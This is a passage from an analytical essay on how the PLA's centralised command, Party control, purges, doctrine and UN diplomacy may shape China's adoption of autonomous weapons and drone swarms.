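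These papers are mainly about software that advises commanders. Xi Jinping might welcome a program that checks a general's plan and still refuse a drone that hunts for targets by itself.

Orders from the top can also overcome resistance. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) describes a PLA culture that discourages innovation and departures from high-level policy. But Xi has made military AI a high-level policy, so this culture should help the PLA to buy drone swarms, even if it makes changing the plan harder afterwards. Units can still comply with an order without becoming ready to use the weapon. When the US Army ordered its helicopter squadrons to adopt the Shadow drone, they learned to report progress, and some left the drone at home. Xi can supply money and order a reorganisation, the two requirements in Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, but training operators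 takes longer.

China may delay autonomous weapons because the Party does not like to delegate. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes an AI that researchers gave supreme command in computer war games but confined to the laboratory because of the principle that "the Party commands the gun". In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect the PLA to have trouble in wartime with targets it hasn't planned for. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, Timothy Heath of RAND, an American research organisation, says the PLA's approvals and top-down control give commanders little reason to show initiative. The PLA may seem unlikely to let a drone choose a target if it won't let a captain do so.

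A general who distrusts a captain's judgement may still trust a machine whose limits the general has set. Suppose a crew finds a missile launcher that will move in ten minutes, but three headquarters must approve the strike in turn, and each takes four minutes. The approval arrives two minutes too late. Giving the captain authority to fire would solve this, and so would a drone programmed the night before to attack that model of launcher in a certain area. With the drone, headquarters still decides what may be attacked. A slow chain of approval can therefore make autonomy more attractive, as long as a senior officer will set the limits and answer for the result.

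This suggests that, under centralised command, autonomous weapons that attack types of target chosen in advance could arrive early, while those that depend on local judgement, such as drones supporting infantry in a town, would probably come later or be given little autonomy. *The PLA and Mission Command* supports part of this. It describes soldiers who must increasingly follow central orders and rely on automated decisions, and warns that such a force is vulnerable to cyberattack.

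### Commanders, commissars and vacant posts

The Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, heads the PLA. *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a German study from SWP, describes an "extreme centralisation of decision-making power" in the chairman's hands.

In each larger PLA unit, a Party committee decides major issues, and a commander shares responsibility with a political commissar of equal rank, who usually leads the committee. T2COM's *PLAA Political Officers* (2025), a US Army publication, credits this system with cohesion and quick responses to soldiers' problems, but describes its divided command as a weakness. Jones and colleagues think divided command could cause disagreement and slow the PLA's response in combat.

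A unit with autonomous drones would have to decide whether choosing a search area is a major issue for the committee or a routine one for the commander. If it is a major issue, changing the area might require a meeting. Outsiders don't know which it would be, and there is no recent combat record because the PLA has not fought a war for decades. Jones and colleagues interviewed foreign military personnel who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. They can describe how a Chinese pilot behaved, but not who approved the manoeuvre or how long the approval took.

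In April 2024, China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had run its information warfare, and put separate forces for space, cyberspace and networks directly under the Central Military Commission. With one force in charge of networks, the PLA could end up with fewer rival systems than the American services have built.

The later changes were less orderly. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August, only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees held barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts and acting officers held nearly half.

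An acting commander might delay signing a broad authorisation for an autonomous weapon because one mistake could end their career, but this is a guess about motives. Lim notes that another analyst, Joel Wuthnow, considers the disruption temporary.

### What Chinese officers write about human control

Chinese doctrine describes three overlapping phases of modernisation, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Mechanisation adds modern equipment, informatisation adds networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI. RAND (2026) calls intelligentisation one of Xi's top priorities.

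The PLA is still working out how to fight this way. In 2020 it issued the first text in its current generation of doctrine, 21 years after the previous generation, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). PLA leaders have acknowledged that they cannot update doctrine continuously as they learn. A weapon that needs new tactics every few months would fit badly into such a system, unless units improvised.

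The official message on human control is consistent. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander. Their share of all articles mentioning AI rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim presents the increase as growing insistence, although the number of these articles grew only slightly faster than the number linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same years.

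The usual justification is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Writers make this case in terms of battle more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. Lim cautions that officers can also use professional language to defend political interests. The commission authorises everything in the newspaper, so the articles are good evidence of its public position but not of what commanders do.

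That position leaves more room for autonomous weapons than it first seems to. PLA Daily has endorsed a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). The Plover, the hypothetical drone that hunts rocket launchers, would fit this model even in its autonomous mode, because a commander plans the attack by setting the target type and search area.

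Since July 2026, several PLA Daily writers have argued for giving frontline commanders more freedom. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes an October article by Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin, who wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities while seeking approval "level by level". They proposed automatically widening a unit's authority under a sudden threat and narrowing it afterwards, while keeping larger operations under central command. In November, two air force researchers explained how Ukrainian units with Delta can strike without further approval if they already have authority and the target is in their assigned area.

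A rule based on areas and conditions would suit machines as well as officers, because software can check areas and conditions. But these are newspaper proposals, and the November article was about a foreign army.

Chinese military writers also disagree about how fast to adopt AI. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a commentary urged the PLA to speed up after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Two months later, another commentary warned of the "severe threat" from AI that alters facts to match its users' biases, Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. This danger seems especially serious in a hierarchy where people already hesitate to contradict the commander.

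### Training records and training data

In May 2026, an official article urged commanders to improve their technical skills and use new equipment boldly. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026) called this a rare warning from a military that regularly shows off its latest weapons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has caught up, partly because units may lie about it. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption. At the end of 2025, the commission issued disciplinary rules against "fabricated training results". Its leaders therefore seem to think the practice is common enough to matter, but the rules do not show how common it is.

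Lim argues that the purges make honest reporting more dangerous and that false reports could corrupt the data used to train military AI. About 340 of the articles in Lim's collection connect AI with data quality, and some warn that skewed data could make a model direct fire at less important targets. None of them links bad data to officers' fear of the purges. The writers may not see the connection, or may be unable to print it.

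This argument applies best to software that relies on human reports, such as a program that recommends which brigade to send. As Lim acknowledges, systems that learn from sensor data are much less exposed to false reports. A false readiness report doesn't affect a drone's ability to tell a lorry from a launcher. For autonomous weapons, the harm would more likely come through certification. A unit could declare its operators ready to supervise a drone when they have hardly practised with it, and headquarters would count the weapon as fielded.

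### Swarms on show and weapons in service

China has had autonomous weapons since at least the 1990s, when it bought Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars. The Harpy suits centralised command because it attacks one class of target and needs no decision from a junior officer during flight.

The newer systems are harder to assess. Most of the public evidence comes from an earlier stage than fielding.

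| System | Public evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a drone swarm launched from a vehicle | State television broadcast, March 2026 | Demonstration |
| J-20 fighter that directs drones | Model at the 2024 Zhuhai air show | Display |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | Purchase request, 2023–24 | Request |
| AI "commander" | Computer war games | Laboratory |

The US Department of Defense reported that the unmanned systems China advertised as using AI generally still needed people to pilot them, program fixed targets or provide extensive inputs. It judged the AI features at the Zhuhai show to be modest or aspirational. This assessment is more credible because the Pentagon has little reason to play down Chinese weapons when it asks Congress for money. But the report mostly covers 2024, so China may have made considerable progress since.

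Researchers at CETC, a state-owned electronics company, wrote in September 2026 that China was moving from small swarm demonstrations to systematic deployment. They cautioned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). They wanted survivability evaluated, among other qualities, and a television broadcast can't establish how many drones would survive jamming.

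Purchase requests are more specific than broadcasts, but they only record what a buyer wanted. Most of those that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The collection excludes classified documents and contains no orders for major weapons. The request about 80 aircraft called for control over distances of more than 200 miles, but it does not show that anyone built the system or that one person would operate it.

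The PLA would struggle to keep its promise of human control if one operator ran a large swarm. An operator who spends a minute on each drone could approve at most 20 targets in a 20-minute attack. In a swarm of 80, the other 60 drones would need targets chosen before launch or would have to choose their own. A claim that one soldier can control a swarm may therefore apply only to its flight path.

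To prepare for a technically advanced enemy, the PLA trains against professional "blue forces" that imitate American equipment and tactics, according to the US Department of Defense. Infantry brigades are also trying out defences against drones, though analysts in The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) warn of duplicated effort. Neither activity proves that the PLA trains against enemy AI, since a person can pilot the drones in an exercise and a blue force can copy American tactics without American software. Better evidence would be an exercise in which troops tried to fool an opponent's recognition software with decoys.

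Outside observers have been uncertain for years about how advanced China's military AI is. Kania (2020) found in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that weapons advertised as autonomous built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was difficult to evaluate. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through the current force.

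### The weapons China would ban

At the UN, China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five basic characteristics of such weapons.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough force to kill |
| Autonomy | People have no control during the whole task |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it starts |
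| Indiscriminate effect | It kills regardless of conditions or targets |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations |

Few commanders would want a weapon with all five characteristics, least of all in an army that insists on control. The Plover attacks only one kind of target and doesn't learn during its flight, so China could field a similar weapon without breaking the ban it proposes. The draft UN text would affect many more weapons because it limits targets, duration and area.

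China's paper also describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. People cannot suspend a jammed Plover, so it is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. This is a large gap because jamming is one of the main reasons to give a drone autonomy. The list of characteristics is not exhaustive, so Chinese diplomats could close the gap later.

More governments might accept a narrow ban, and they could widen it later. But it gives a Chinese programme manager little reason to delay a weapon now. China does not appear to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so any stricter limits would have to come from internal rules that outsiders cannot read.
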